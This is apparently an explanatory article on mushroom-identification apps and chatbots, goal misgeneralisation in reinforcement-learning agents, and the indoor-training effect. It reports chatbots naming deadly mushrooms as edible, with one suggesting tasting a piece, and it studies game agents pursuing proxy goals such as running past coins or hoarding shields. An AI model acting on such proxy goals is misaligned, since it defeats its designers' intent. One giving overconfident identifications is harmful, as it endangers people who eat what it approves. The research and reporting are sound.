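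A mushroom app can't correctly name a species outside its list, even from a perfect photo, and some apps recognise few species. *Automatic Fungi Recognition* (2022) describes three popular apps that recognised 210, 530 and 900 species in 2021. North America alone has more than 5,000 species of fleshy mushrooms, according to a report by the consumer group Public Citizen that Gizmodo covered.

### Confidence without evidence

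An app could refuse to answer when its top probability is low, but an unfamiliar mushroom can get a very high one. With two classes, softmax reduces to

P(edible) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

where s is the score for "edible" minus the score for "poisonous". In an invented example, a classifier uses only the width of the cap. The caps in its training data are 5 to 15 centimetres wide, the wider ones are more often edible, and the classifier learns s = (width − 10)/2.

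| Cap width | Score s | Probability of "edible" |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cm | 1 | 73% |
| 15 cm, the widest in training | 2.5 | 92% |
| 30 cm | 10 | 99.995% |

The score rises from 1 to 10 because the formula continues in a straight line past the end of the data. The training data contained no evidence about 30-centimetre caps, yet the classifier gives this mushroom a more confident score than any it trained on. A real network combines many features, but its last step is usually linear too, so a new species with an unusually strong version of a familiar feature can get an extreme score.

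Chat models have a similar weakness. Moonshot AI's WorldVQA benchmark tests whether they can name what is in a picture. According to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*, Gemini 3 Pro, the leading model at the time, got 47.4% right, and every model tested reported high confidence even when wrong.

### Twenty years of photographs, then next year's mushrooms

Most research on this problem uses the Atlas of Danish Fungi, where members of the public submit photographs and experts identify the species. *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset built from about 350,000 of these observations, collected over 20 years. It uses observations up to 2021 for training, those from 2022 for validation and those from 2023 for testing. Splitting the data by year imitates the use of an app, which has to identify mushrooms found after its training ended.

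Species become more or less common from year to year (a label shift), and new ones appear. The test year includes 1,000 species with no training examples, which account for about 1,700 of the 50,084 test observations (3.4%). The best classifier's accuracy was 75.3% on species that occurred in training.

FungiCLEF, an annual competition built on the same atlas, used a shorter training list of 1,604 species, so more of its test mushrooms belonged to species absent from training. The correct answer for these was "unknown". In 2023, they made up about 30% of the observations in the validation and public test sets. In 2024, 649 of the 1,398 test species were absent from training.

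Both years had a separate score for confusing poisonous and edible mushrooms. The penalty was 100 for calling a poisonous mushroom edible, 1 for calling an edible one poisonous, and 0 for confusing two species with the same status. Any species not marked as poisonous counted as edible.

Picek, Šulc and colleagues (2023) report in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* that the 2023 winner called 5.31% of poisonous specimens edible and 2.05% of edible ones poisonous. Its average penalty was 0.153. These figures imply that about 2.5% of the test observations were poisonous, as do the other teams' results. At that rate, about 250 of every 10,000 mushrooms would be poisonous, and the winner would call 13 of them edible. Those 13 errors would make up 87% of its penalty, and about 200 false alarms would make up the rest.

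Another 2023 score set a penalty of 10 for giving a new species a known name, but only 0.1 for calling a known species unknown. The winner's average penalty was 1.9. A program that answered "unknown" to every picture would have averaged less than 0.1, although it would never have identified a species. Picek and colleagues note that none of the teams that described their methods had adapted their decisions to each of the scores.

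The best teams of 2024 did better on poisonous mushrooms. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024* (Picek, Šulc and Matas, 2024) is the source for every row of the table except the last. A team could submit a different system for each score, so the columns don't always add up.

| Team | Species errors, including "unknown" | Poison penalty | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IES (winner) | 27.6% | 0.081 | 0.362 |
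| Jack Etheredge | 24.0% | 0.082 | 0.407 |
| upupup | 37.7% | 0.072 | 0.513 |
| Organisers' baseline | 50.0% | 0.651 | 1.153 |
| DS@GT, after the competition | 21.6% | 0.129 | 0.345 |

The upupup team called poisonous mushrooms edible at most about seven times per 10,000 observations, assuming those errors made up its entire penalty. But it had the highest species error of the top three teams. DS@GT had the fewest species errors but a higher poison penalty than any of those three.

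Chiu, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning*, found that accuracy and safety did not improve together in their DS@GT system. On their own test data, averaging two models raised accuracy from about 75% to 78%. The pair's poison penalty was 0.385, higher than the 0.282 to 0.322 that the best models from one of the two training runs scored individually.

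In 2025, the competition dropped the "unknown" answer and the poison penalty. It covered rare species with one to four training observations each, and ranked the 74 teams by top-5 accuracy, the share of observations for which a system's five guesses include the right name. The winner reached 78.9%. Janouskova, Matas and Picek (2025) explain in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* that they chose this measure because many species look alike and a shortlist can help an expert.

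Top-5 accuracy omits most of what someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom needs to know. It counts a list of four edible species followed by the death cap as a success if the mushroom is a death cap, and it counts a list without the right species as one failure whether the mistake is harmless or deadly. Because every test species had appeared in training, the score also doesn't measure performance on new species. FungiCLEF belonged to the LifeCLEF series, but none of the five LifeCLEF challenges that ImageCLEF lists for 2026 is about fungi.

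### When to answer "edible"

Let p be the probability that a mushroom is poisonous. With FungiCLEF's penalties, the answer "edible" costs 100p on average and the answer "poisonous" costs 1 − p. "Edible" is therefore the better answer only if

100p < 1 − p, or p < 1/101

which is about 0.99%. Suppose a classifier gives 60% to one edible species, 37% to another and 3% to a poisonous one. The most likely species is edible, but answering "edible" costs 3 on average and answering "poisonous" costs 0.97. The winning system of 2024 applied a similar idea by moving edible species down its ranking when there was a significant chance of poison.

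Calling a poisonous mushroom edible can kill someone, while calling an edible one poisonous wastes a meal, so weighting the first error 100 times as heavily as the second is arguably too low. At 10,000 to 1, the highest acceptable probability that a mushroom called edible is poisonous falls to about 0.01%.

Neither limit helps if p is wrong. The cap-width classifier gives the 12-centimetre mushroom a 27% chance of being poisonous, so the rule rejects it. It gives the 30-centimetre mushroom a 0.0045% chance, so the rule accepts it even at a penalty ratio of 10,000 to 1. The classifier's estimate implies an average penalty below 0.005 under FungiCLEF's scoring for calling mushrooms that size edible, but if 20% of them are poisonous, the average penalty is 20.

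The calculation needs to include the chance u that the species is new:

p = (1 − u) × p_known + u × p_new

Here p_known is the chance that the mushroom is poisonous if the classifier knows its species, and p_new is the chance if it does not. With p_known at 0.5% and p_new at 20%, any u above about 2.5% pushes p over the limit of 1/101. A rough estimate of u could therefore prevent many dangerous answers, if the estimate rises when the species is new.

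### Ways to flag an unfamiliar mushroom

The simplest method answers "unknown" when the maximum softmax probability falls below a threshold. It fails on overconfident answers, and it also ignores the overall size of the scores, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. The scores 12, 10 and 10 give the same maximum probability (79%) as 2, 0 and 0, although the first set may come from a mushroom with many familiar features and the second from one with few.

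Using the largest logit instead keeps the difference, since 12 is much higher than 2. The energy score does so too, but takes all the logits into account:

E = −ln Σ exp(zⱼ)

Lower energy means a more familiar input. The two sets of scores have energies of −12.2 and −2.2. When one logit is far above the others, the energy is almost equal to the negative of that logit, so the two methods give nearly the same ranking. Both still depend on the classifier's own scores, so a new species that scores very highly for a known one will pass either test.

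Another method uses distance in feature space. Researchers average the embeddings (lists of numbers) that the network produces for the training pictures of each species, and treat a new photograph as suspicious if its embedding is far from every average. This should catch a shoe or a 30-centimetre cap, but the embedding of a new species that closely resembles a known one will be near that species' average.

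Picek and colleagues compared three of these methods on FungiTastic, using either BEiT, which they had trained on the mushroom photographs, or DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder. They did not test the energy score.

| Method | BEiT: AUC | BEiT: TNR at 95% TPR | DINOv2: AUC | DINOv2: TNR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.8% | 25.3% | 82.4% | 32.5% |
| Largest logit | 83.9% | 27.7% | 74.5% | 36.9% |
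| Distance to nearest species average | 73.9% | 23.2% | 69.2% | 12.1% |

AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random mushroom from a known species as more familiar than a random one from a new species, and guessing gives 50%. The other columns give the share of one group that the method gets right when its threshold is set to get 95% of the other group right. The paper does not specify which group the 95% refers to, so the best method either recognises only 36.9% of new mushrooms as new or recognises only 36.9% of known ones as known.

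On the first reading, about 340 of 10,000 test photographs would show new species. The best method would flag 125 of these and give each of the other 215 the name of a known species. It would also flag 483 photographs of known species, so about four out of five warnings would be false.

Distance did worst with both networks, as one would expect if many of the new species resemble known ones. Janouskova and colleagues point out that some species can be told apart only by their DNA or their spores under a microscope. No method can recover that information from an ordinary photograph. Other observations can help a little. When Picek and colleagues gave one classifier the habitat, the month and the material the mushroom was growing on, its accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points.

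Engineers can also train a classifier on examples of species outside its known list. Chiu and colleagues added such mushrooms to their training data under the label "unknown". This gives the system an output for new species, but the examples come from one year's finds, and the next year's may look different.

### Tests of apps and chat models

Toxicologists in Victoria, Australia, tested three phone apps after seeing more poisonings in which an app had identified a poisonous species as edible. In *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, three researchers independently ran photographs of 78 specimens through each app.

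| App | Poisonous mushrooms identified correctly | Death caps identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 44% | 60% |
| iNaturalist | 40% | 27% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 30% | 67% |

The intervals around the figures for poisonous mushrooms were wide, running from 0% to 95% for Picture Mushroom, so the ranking of the apps means little. A wrong name was also not always dangerous, since an app might have confused two poisonous species. The study concludes that the apps, used alone, are not reliable enough to rule out exposure to a poisonous mushroom.

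*EAPCCT 2022 identification of mushrooms* reports that Belgium's poison centre ran 99 tests of an online identification tool on mushrooms known to be harmless. The tool gave what counted as a reliable identification in 33 tests. Nine of those 33 identifications (27%) were wrong, even though withholding an answer in the other two-thirds of tests should make the remaining answers safer.

A larger comparison in the journal *npj Science of Food* tested 12 tools on more than 100 photographs of almost 60 species. According to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times' *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, the best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten. One tool identified a mushroom as an apple. The newspaper adds that apps tend to show a single name without the underlying probabilities.

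Chat models have improved quickly at identifying mushrooms. *Transfer Learning and Mixup for Fine-Grained Few-Shot Fungi Classification* (Tam, Gustineli and Miyaguchi, 2025) tested four inexpensive models on FungiCLEF's rare species, and their first five guesses included the right name only 3% to 14% of the time. In 2026, the company Quesma tested newer models on 1,040 FungiTastic photographs of 55 species, mostly edible or deadly ones found in Poland. These species are much more familiar, so the results are not directly comparable. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, giving the right name first 65% of the time and within its first five guesses 85% of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored 54% and 73%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 51% and 70%.

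Some of the errors would have been dangerous. The table shows how often the answers for five deadly species were right, and how often they named an edible mushroom instead:

| Deadly species | Correct | Named as an edible species | A typical edible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | Grisette |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% | Sheathed woodtuft |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% | The miller |
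| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% | Chanterelle |
| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% | White dapperling |

The best models mistook 11% to 12% of the poisonous mushrooms for edible ones, and Grok 4.6 mistook 28%, according to Centrum.cz's *Chatbot říká, že je houba jedlá. Vážně byste mu věřili?* Quesma had told the models to reply with five Latin names and nothing else, so they could not answer "unknown" or add a warning, much like an app with a closed list.

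Quesma then asked the models an ordinary question, "What mushroom is that?", about a few hand-picked photographs of poisonous species. For one photograph, all eight answers named an edible mushroom, most often shiitake, but seven of them also warned the user not to eat it. For a photograph of a death cap, one answer suggested a brittlegill and listed tasting a tiny piece and spitting it out as one way to narrow down the species, then advised against eating it. These examples are too few to give a rate, but they suggest that Quesma's stricter test overstates how often a chat model would give a wrong name without any warning.

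### Poisonings after an app or chatbot was wrong

Global Times' *Boy almost dies after family eats poisonous mushrooms* describes a family in China who picked mushrooms that looked like *Termitomyces*, a popular edible kind. They checked the mushrooms with an AI app, which classified them as "non-toxic". The parents and their nine-year-old son fell ill after eating them, and the boy developed acute liver failure. He recovered after eight days in hospital. The app's answer may have removed a doubt that would otherwise have kept the family from eating the mushrooms.

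A 70-year-old man from Nara prefecture, Japan, thought he had found shiitake and oyster mushrooms. Staff at a botanical garden were too busy to look at them, so he sent photographs to a chatbot, which told him they were safe. They were *Omphalotus japonicus*, a poisonous species that people often mistake for edible ones. After eating them, he soon began vomiting and went to hospital, but he recovered fully, according to Minval Politika's *Нейросеть посоветовала японскому пенсионеру съесть ядовитые грибы*, which cites Japan Today.

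ČT24's *Aplikace označila jedovatou muchomůrku za jedlou. Lékaři varují před houbařením s AI* reports that doctors at the IKEM hospital in Prague treated a patient who had eaten a death cap because an app recommended it as edible. The Czech poison centre handled 546 mushroom consultations in September and October, up from 326 in the same months a year earlier. In 479 of the 546 cases, the trouble was only minor. The centre's head doctor said that mushroom pickers were turning to AI to identify mushrooms and to learn how to recognise poisoning. The rise in consultations doesn't show that AI caused more poisonings, because a good mushroom season or greater caution could also produce more calls.

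Such reports show that an app's wrong answer can lead to a serious poisoning, but not how often this happens, because nobody counts the meals that apps correctly approved or prevented. In the Turkish province of Uşak, 187 people sought treatment for suspected mushroom poisoning in 2025 and 96 in the first ten months of 2026, but the figures don't show how many had used an app. The province's health director, Tarık Acar, still warned against the apps in Yeni Asır's *Bu hataya düşmeyin! Uşak'ta mantar zehirlenmelerine karşı hayati uyarı* (2026), because they identify mushrooms only by appearance and cannot detect a toxin.

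*Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review, warns that false reassurance from an app may also lead people to delay seeking treatment after they eat a poisonous mushroom. The review cites the French health agency ANSES, which advises against eating any mushroom that only a phone app has identified.

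## Game agents that keep pursuing a goal after it stops paying

The maze agent went to the yellow gem instead of the red line, but nobody had decided which it should choose. In other games, the designers knew what they wanted and rewarded only that, but agents still learned to pursue something else that had accompanied the reward in training. One agent ran past the coin that gave the only reward, and another kept gathering shields when no monsters were left. More varied training largely prevented both failures, but the researchers already knew what to vary. Newer methods try to reduce how much designers need to know in advance.

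### When a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for agents that learn from reward. It occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to maximise a different reward. To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the policy takes. Either the path comes from an agent heading for some goal, or it comes from a device, a fixed table that gives an action for each observation and has no goal behind it. The probability of the path under the first explanation is an average over possible reward functions R:

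p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

Here η(R) is the prior probability of R, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent maximising R would take the path τ. The probability under the second explanation, p_device, is a similar average over devices. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is on average higher than p_device. If the reward is low and p_device is higher, the policy has a capability failure.

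Suppose a policy walks ten steps straight to the corner where the cheese used to be, on a grid with 100 equally likely goals. An agent has a 90% chance of taking each step towards its goal, with the remaining 10% split equally among the other three directions. The corner alone adds 0.01 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.0035, to p_agent, the probability that an agent would take this path. A device that moves at random would take it with probability 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. The policy therefore counts as goal-directed even though it received no reward. If no more than five of its steps had led towards any one goal, p_agent would be at most about one in 40 million, and the random device would explain the path better.

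On a 20-by-20 grid, this method put the probability that a path came from an agent at 99.99% for paths to a goal's old position and 6.7% for paths that wandered at random unless they met a memorised route. The researchers scripted these paths, so the test did not involve trained agents. They also concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that a sensible η is hard to choose.

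Shah and colleagues give a broader definition that does not depend on reward, so it also covers a language model that asks needless questions. They call a system capable of a task in a given setting if people can tune it to do the task well there quickly compared with training from scratch. In goal misgeneralisation, the system is capable of the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour fits a different goal. If it isn't capable, they count the failure as one of capability, however purposeful the behaviour looks. Their definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

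Their simplest example is a flight-booking assistant that scores flights by adding up weights. The traveller's true weights are −1 for each unit of price, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night, but the assistant has learned +1, −5 and +2. In the training examples, every flight the traveller chose was non-stop and every alternative had a stop, so both sets of weights pick the same flights. Suppose the assistant then has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight priced at 5 and a night flight priced at 9. The flights score −5 and −12 under the traveller's weights but 5 and 11 under the assistant's, so it books the more expensive night flight. The assistant is capable of the intended goal, because changing two weights would fix it, but it isn't capable of choosing the flight with the most legroom, because it has no weight for that.

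### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the platform game from the hedging experiment, an agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place, the agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end.

An agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues found that a program that only moved and jumped to the right, at random, got the coin in 55.5% of such levels. Their trained agent did only slightly better, at 59.1%, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and holes. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward with an invisible coin as with a visible one.

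"Go right" and "go to the wall at the end" would both have worked in training, and different parts of the agent seem to have learned different rules. The training algorithm used two networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from the game. Its predictions were high near the end of the level and highest when the agent stood against the end wall, while a visible coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 runs that reached it. Correcting the critic alone might therefore not correct the actor.

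Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins only in the last fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere.

In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. Teaching them to seek the cheese took more variety in training than in the earlier game. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

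### Keys, shields and trees

An agent can also learn to pursue something that was useful only for getting the reward. In Keys and Chests, a maze game, the agent needs one key to open each chest and receives reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was worth collecting, and then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

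The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the displayed keys too. Langosco and colleagues suggest that "collect keys" may have been easier to learn because the agent encounters keys more often than it receives reward.

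Shah and colleagues placed an agent in Monster Gridworld, a 14-by-14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for each collision with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Shields are therefore useful only while monsters remain.

The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. Trained agents often destroyed all the monsters soon after step 25, so this agent spent most of the test without monsters, which it had rarely experienced in training. It kept collecting shields. It still collected some apples, but fewer than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.

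The agent trained on 25-step episodes received points for apples and never for picking up a shield, which was evidence against valuing shields for their own sake. But preferring shields still scored well within 25 steps. More training would probably not have helped, because the researchers had already trained it for at least three billion steps and its performance had levelled off. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to show what happened after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like the agent trained on 200-step episodes. With no monsters left, it picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

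In Tree Gridworld, the agent's own success causes the distribution shift. The agent gets 1 point for each tree it chops, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. With n trees out of a maximum of 10, the chance of a new tree is

r = max[0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n)/log(11)]

If the formula applies at every step, it gives these waiting times:

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree | Average wait |
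|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28.8% | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 22.4% | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 8.7% | 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 steps |

The best policy in this game leaves most of the trees standing. The agent learned continuously, with no separate test and no resets. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees, and chopping faster always earned more reward. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the game it was playing, and then earned almost no reward for a long time. Eventually the trees grew back, and the agent learned to chop mainly when at least seven were standing. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never grew back.

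Continual learning is therefore only a partial safeguard, because an agent can't learn from a mistake that leaves it nothing to learn from. It is less clear that the agent was pursuing the wrong goal. It may not yet have been able to manage the trees, which would make this a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' own definition. But they count chopping at a given speed among its capabilities, so on their view it only needed to slow down. The long recovery doesn't settle the question, because with no trees the agent had almost nothing to practise on.

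### Following a guide that is always wrong

The agent that followed a misleading guide around coloured spheres came from an existing project on how agents can learn by watching others. In training, the guide was reliable but sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, so the agent learned to remember the order of the spheres as well as to follow. It received reward only for its own visits to the spheres, but it was also trained to predict where the guide was.

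Shah and colleagues found that with the misleading partner, the agent scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. Doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1, while following the partner earned a large negative total. The agent's inputs included its past reward, so it had the information it needed to stop following. But a good partner would rarely have led it to a penalty during training, so it had little reason to learn to stop following when penalized.

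The agent's original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn when to follow and when not to. Shah and colleagues repeated the suggestion but did not test it on this agent.

### Are these examples contrived?

A reasonable objection is that researchers built most of these games to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about many of their examples and say those examples therefore provide little information about how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice.

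The DeepMind team that made Monster Gridworld says this environment in particular needed a good deal of adjustment before it gave clean results. The team knew from the start which failure it wanted to produce. Early agents ran from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In other versions, the agents moved almost at random. The team also tried many ideas that never worked well enough to publish.

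A designed example can still show that an agent trained with a correct reward may not learn the intended goal, and researchers can use it to test remedies. It cannot provide a failure rate, because unsuccessful attempts to produce such examples are unreported. The case of the misleading guide is better evidence that the problem can arise unintentionally, because the developers built the agent for another purpose. But it is only one case, and the researchers still had to supply a guide that was always wrong.

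Langosco and colleagues argue that the conditions for this failure are common. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy, a goal that coincides with the intended one in training but not in the new setting. Most complex tasks probably meet both conditions. However, Langosco and colleagues accept that these conditions only make the failure possible, and that whether it happens depends mostly on which goals the training algorithm tends to favour.

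The share of exceptions needed in the training data varies between games, so the 2% figure from CoinRun is not a safe general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied, in three grid games, the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal required different behaviour. With ordinary training on random levels, a mouse that should go to cheese lying on a dish learned the right goal when about 1% of levels separated the cheese from the dish. Agents needed about 10% in a version where the cheese was usually in a corner, and in a version of Keys and Chests.

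### Training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short

The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose looks for these rare levels automatically. For a policy π in a level θ, the regret is the difference between the best possible average reward and the reward the policy earns:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V is the average reward. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible:

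min over π of max over θ of G(π, θ)

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99.5% of mazes, and a policy always goes to the corner. If reaching the cheese is worth 1, the policy earns 0.995 on average, so ordinary training could stop at this policy, much as it could stop at "red and round" in the house. But in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the policy's regret is 1. An adversary that picks the training mazes can keep choosing such mazes until the policy goes to the cheese.

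Group DRO, which trained bird classifiers on their worst group, works on a similar principle but needs someone to label the groups. Using regret instead of reward also keeps the adversary from choosing mazes in which the mouse cannot reach the cheese. The mouse can learn nothing from these mazes, and their regret is zero because every policy gets zero reward in them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible result on this measure will earn within ε of the best possible reward in the new setting. This holds for any new mix of levels if the adversary could have chosen those levels and the agent can observe the whole level. The theorem assumes that the adversary always finds the worst levels, but the adversaries used in practice do not always find them.

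One method samples ordinary training levels and keeps training the agent on those with the highest estimated regret. Another, called ACCEL, also makes small changes to these levels to create more like them. When 1% of mazes had the cheese away from the corner, agents trained with any tested version of these methods learned to find it, while agents trained the ordinary way did not.

Keys and Chests was harder because of how the methods estimate regret. Regret depends on the best possible reward, which is usually unknown, so the methods substitute the highest reward the agent has earned in that level. In mazes with many keys and few chests, the agent rarely earned a high reward by chance, so the estimated regret was too low and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers calculated the best possible reward exactly, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three games, even when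 only one training level in 100,000 was informative.

The simulator must be able to produce levels that reveal any proxy the agent might learn, and the reward must be correct in those levels, but the designer doesn't need to know which proxy or which levels these are. If no such levels ever appear, replaying levels cannot help. ACCEL could still succeed in that case, but only if its changes to levels could move the cheese out of the corner.

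### Feedback from a language model or an expert

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo to check whether an agent was learning the wrong goal. They trained the agent on mazes with the cheese in or near the top right corner, paused training two-thirds of the way through, and gave GPT-4 Turbo descriptions of 300 runs. In 80% of queries, its output identified the agent's failure to distinguish the cheese from the cheese's usual location.

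The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere and had the model compare pairs of runs. They trained a new reward on its preferences and used it for the rest of the agent's training in the original mazes. They tried ten sizes for the region where the cheese could appear in training. The agent did better in the new mazes for seven of the sizes and about the same for the other three. The agent did not improve when the cheese was always in the same place, because the remaining training still contained no maze in which going to the corner was a mistake.

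GPT-4 Turbo solved only 10% of the mazes, but it correctly judged whether a given path reached the cheese 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method needs no reward from the new mazes, but someone has to build them and run the agent in them. GPT-4 Turbo also listed several other possible causes of failure, such as moving walls and false cheeses. The researchers followed up only the cheese's location because they already knew it was the problem, whereas a designer who didn't know would have to check the whole list.

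An agent can also ask for help after it enters the new setting. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested this in CoinRun, where the expert was a second agent trained with randomly placed coins. The first agent did better when it asked for help whenever it was uncertain about its next move. But it asked most often after reaching the right-hand wall and finding no coin, and rarely when it passed the coin. Asking at random times worked better, and using a detector of unusual images to decide when to ask worked no better than asking at random.

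To find out why, the researchers trained two systems on the new levels to decide when to ask. One received the game's images and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the original agent's internal features. It asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and seemed to rely on ledges, where coins often lay. The original agent had apparently not learned to represent the coin, so no measure of its uncertainty could detect that the coin had moved.

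This makes CoinRun a harder case for Shah and colleagues' definition, since an agent that doesn't represent coins might not seem capable of collecting them. But it can already run, jump and avoid monsters. After Armstrong and colleagues corrected their agent's reward, its success rose noticeably with 100,000 more steps of training, compared with 200 million steps for the ordinary agent. That is probably quick enough to count as tuning an existing capability.

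### Predicting the learned goal

Researchers in 2026 also tried to identify a wrong goal before the agent meets a situation that exposes it. Brown and Young took their model of how maze agents come to value colours and shapes and extended it to 298 agents, some trained on one object and others on two in succession. In the model, training on an object raises the values of its features until the value of the whole object reaches a fixed target.

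Suppose the target is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent trains on a red cross and then on a red ring:

| Feature | Value after the red cross | Value after the red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.25 |

When the second stage begins, the red ring is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so "ring" gains only half the value it would have gained without the earlier training. The agent would then prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, even though it trained on a ring most recently. In Brown and Young's real agents, too, a feature shared by both goals limited how much value the new feature gained.

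The model predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages even when the researchers had fitted it only to agents trained in one stage. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to explain relatively little overall. To use the model, a designer has to know which features distinguish the objects and have similar agents to fit it to. The designer can use its predictions to spot a wrong goal, but has to correct the goal by other means.

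The problem may be easier to see in a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent whose policy was a decision tree, a series of simple tests that lead to an action. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve that one layout instead of heading for the goal and avoiding lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from reading the tree. Getting stuck is closer to a capability failure under either definition, although the researchers present it as goal misgeneralisation.

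## Agents that do better outdoors for having trained indoors

The agent that ran past the coin needed more varied training, but some kinds of variation make training worse. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) trained agents on ordinary versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, then tested them on versions with random disturbances. In several of these tests, these agents did better than agents trained on the disturbed versions.

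The term "indoor" comes from an analogy with tennis. A beginner may learn the strokes faster indoors than on a windy court, and may then play better in the wind than someone who learned there. The experiment involved no robots or outdoor scenes. In related work, researchers training neural networks and simulated robots have also found that noise from the start can spoil training, but in several of these studies they got good results by adding it gradually.

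### Adding noise to a game

Researchers usually describe a task for an agent that learns from rewards as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability pᵢⱼ that a given action in state i leads to state j. In Pac-Man, a state is an arrangement of Pac-Man, the ghosts, the walls and the remaining food. Pac-Man always moves as the agent commands, but the ghosts move at random, so even the "noise-free" game involves chance.

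Bono and colleagues listed every state their small games could reach and calculated all the transition probabilities. They then added a random number δᵢⱼ to each one and rescaled the results to sum to 1:

new pᵢⱼ = (|S| pᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ) / (|S| + Σⱼ δᵢⱼ)

|S| is the number of states. The random numbers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the low-noise games and 0.5 in the high-noise games. The researchers drew new ones before every game.

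This noise injection allows moves that the ordinary rules forbid, such as a ghost jumping across the board. Half the random numbers are negative, which would give some forbidden moves a negative probability. If the software sets those probabilities to zero, about 4% of moves in the low-noise games and 17% in the high-noise games end somewhere the ordinary rules forbid. Multiplying pᵢⱼ by |S| keeps these shares about the same however many states a game has.

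### When the clean-trained agents won

The experiment compared an agent trained on the ordinary game with one trained on the noisy game, and tested both on the noisy game. It covered 60 game variants (33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and nine of Breakout), which differed in layout, noise level and how the ghosts or the computer's paddle moved. Each result is an average over 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 games.

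On one Pac-Man layout, the clean-trained agents did better than the noise-trained agents at both noise levels, with two learning algorithms and two ways of choosing which moves to explore. They also did at least as well in the reported Pong and Breakout comparisons. With 500 agents per result, however, even a small difference would be statistically significant.

Jumping ghosts are not a realistic disturbance, so the researchers also changed the games in more natural ways. MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* describes a Pac-Man game in which the ghosts moved normally but favoured up and down over left and right. Agents trained on the noise-free game still did better in this version. In Pong, agents trained against one kind of computer paddle did slightly better against a second kind than agents trained against that second kind. But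 the paper's text and a figure caption differ on which paddle was used for training, so it is unclear whether the better agents had trained on the simpler game.

The clean-trained agents did worse than the noise-trained agents on another Pac-Man layout with a randomly moving ghost. The paper covers 60 variants but refers to only "several" cases of the effect.

### What the agents had explored

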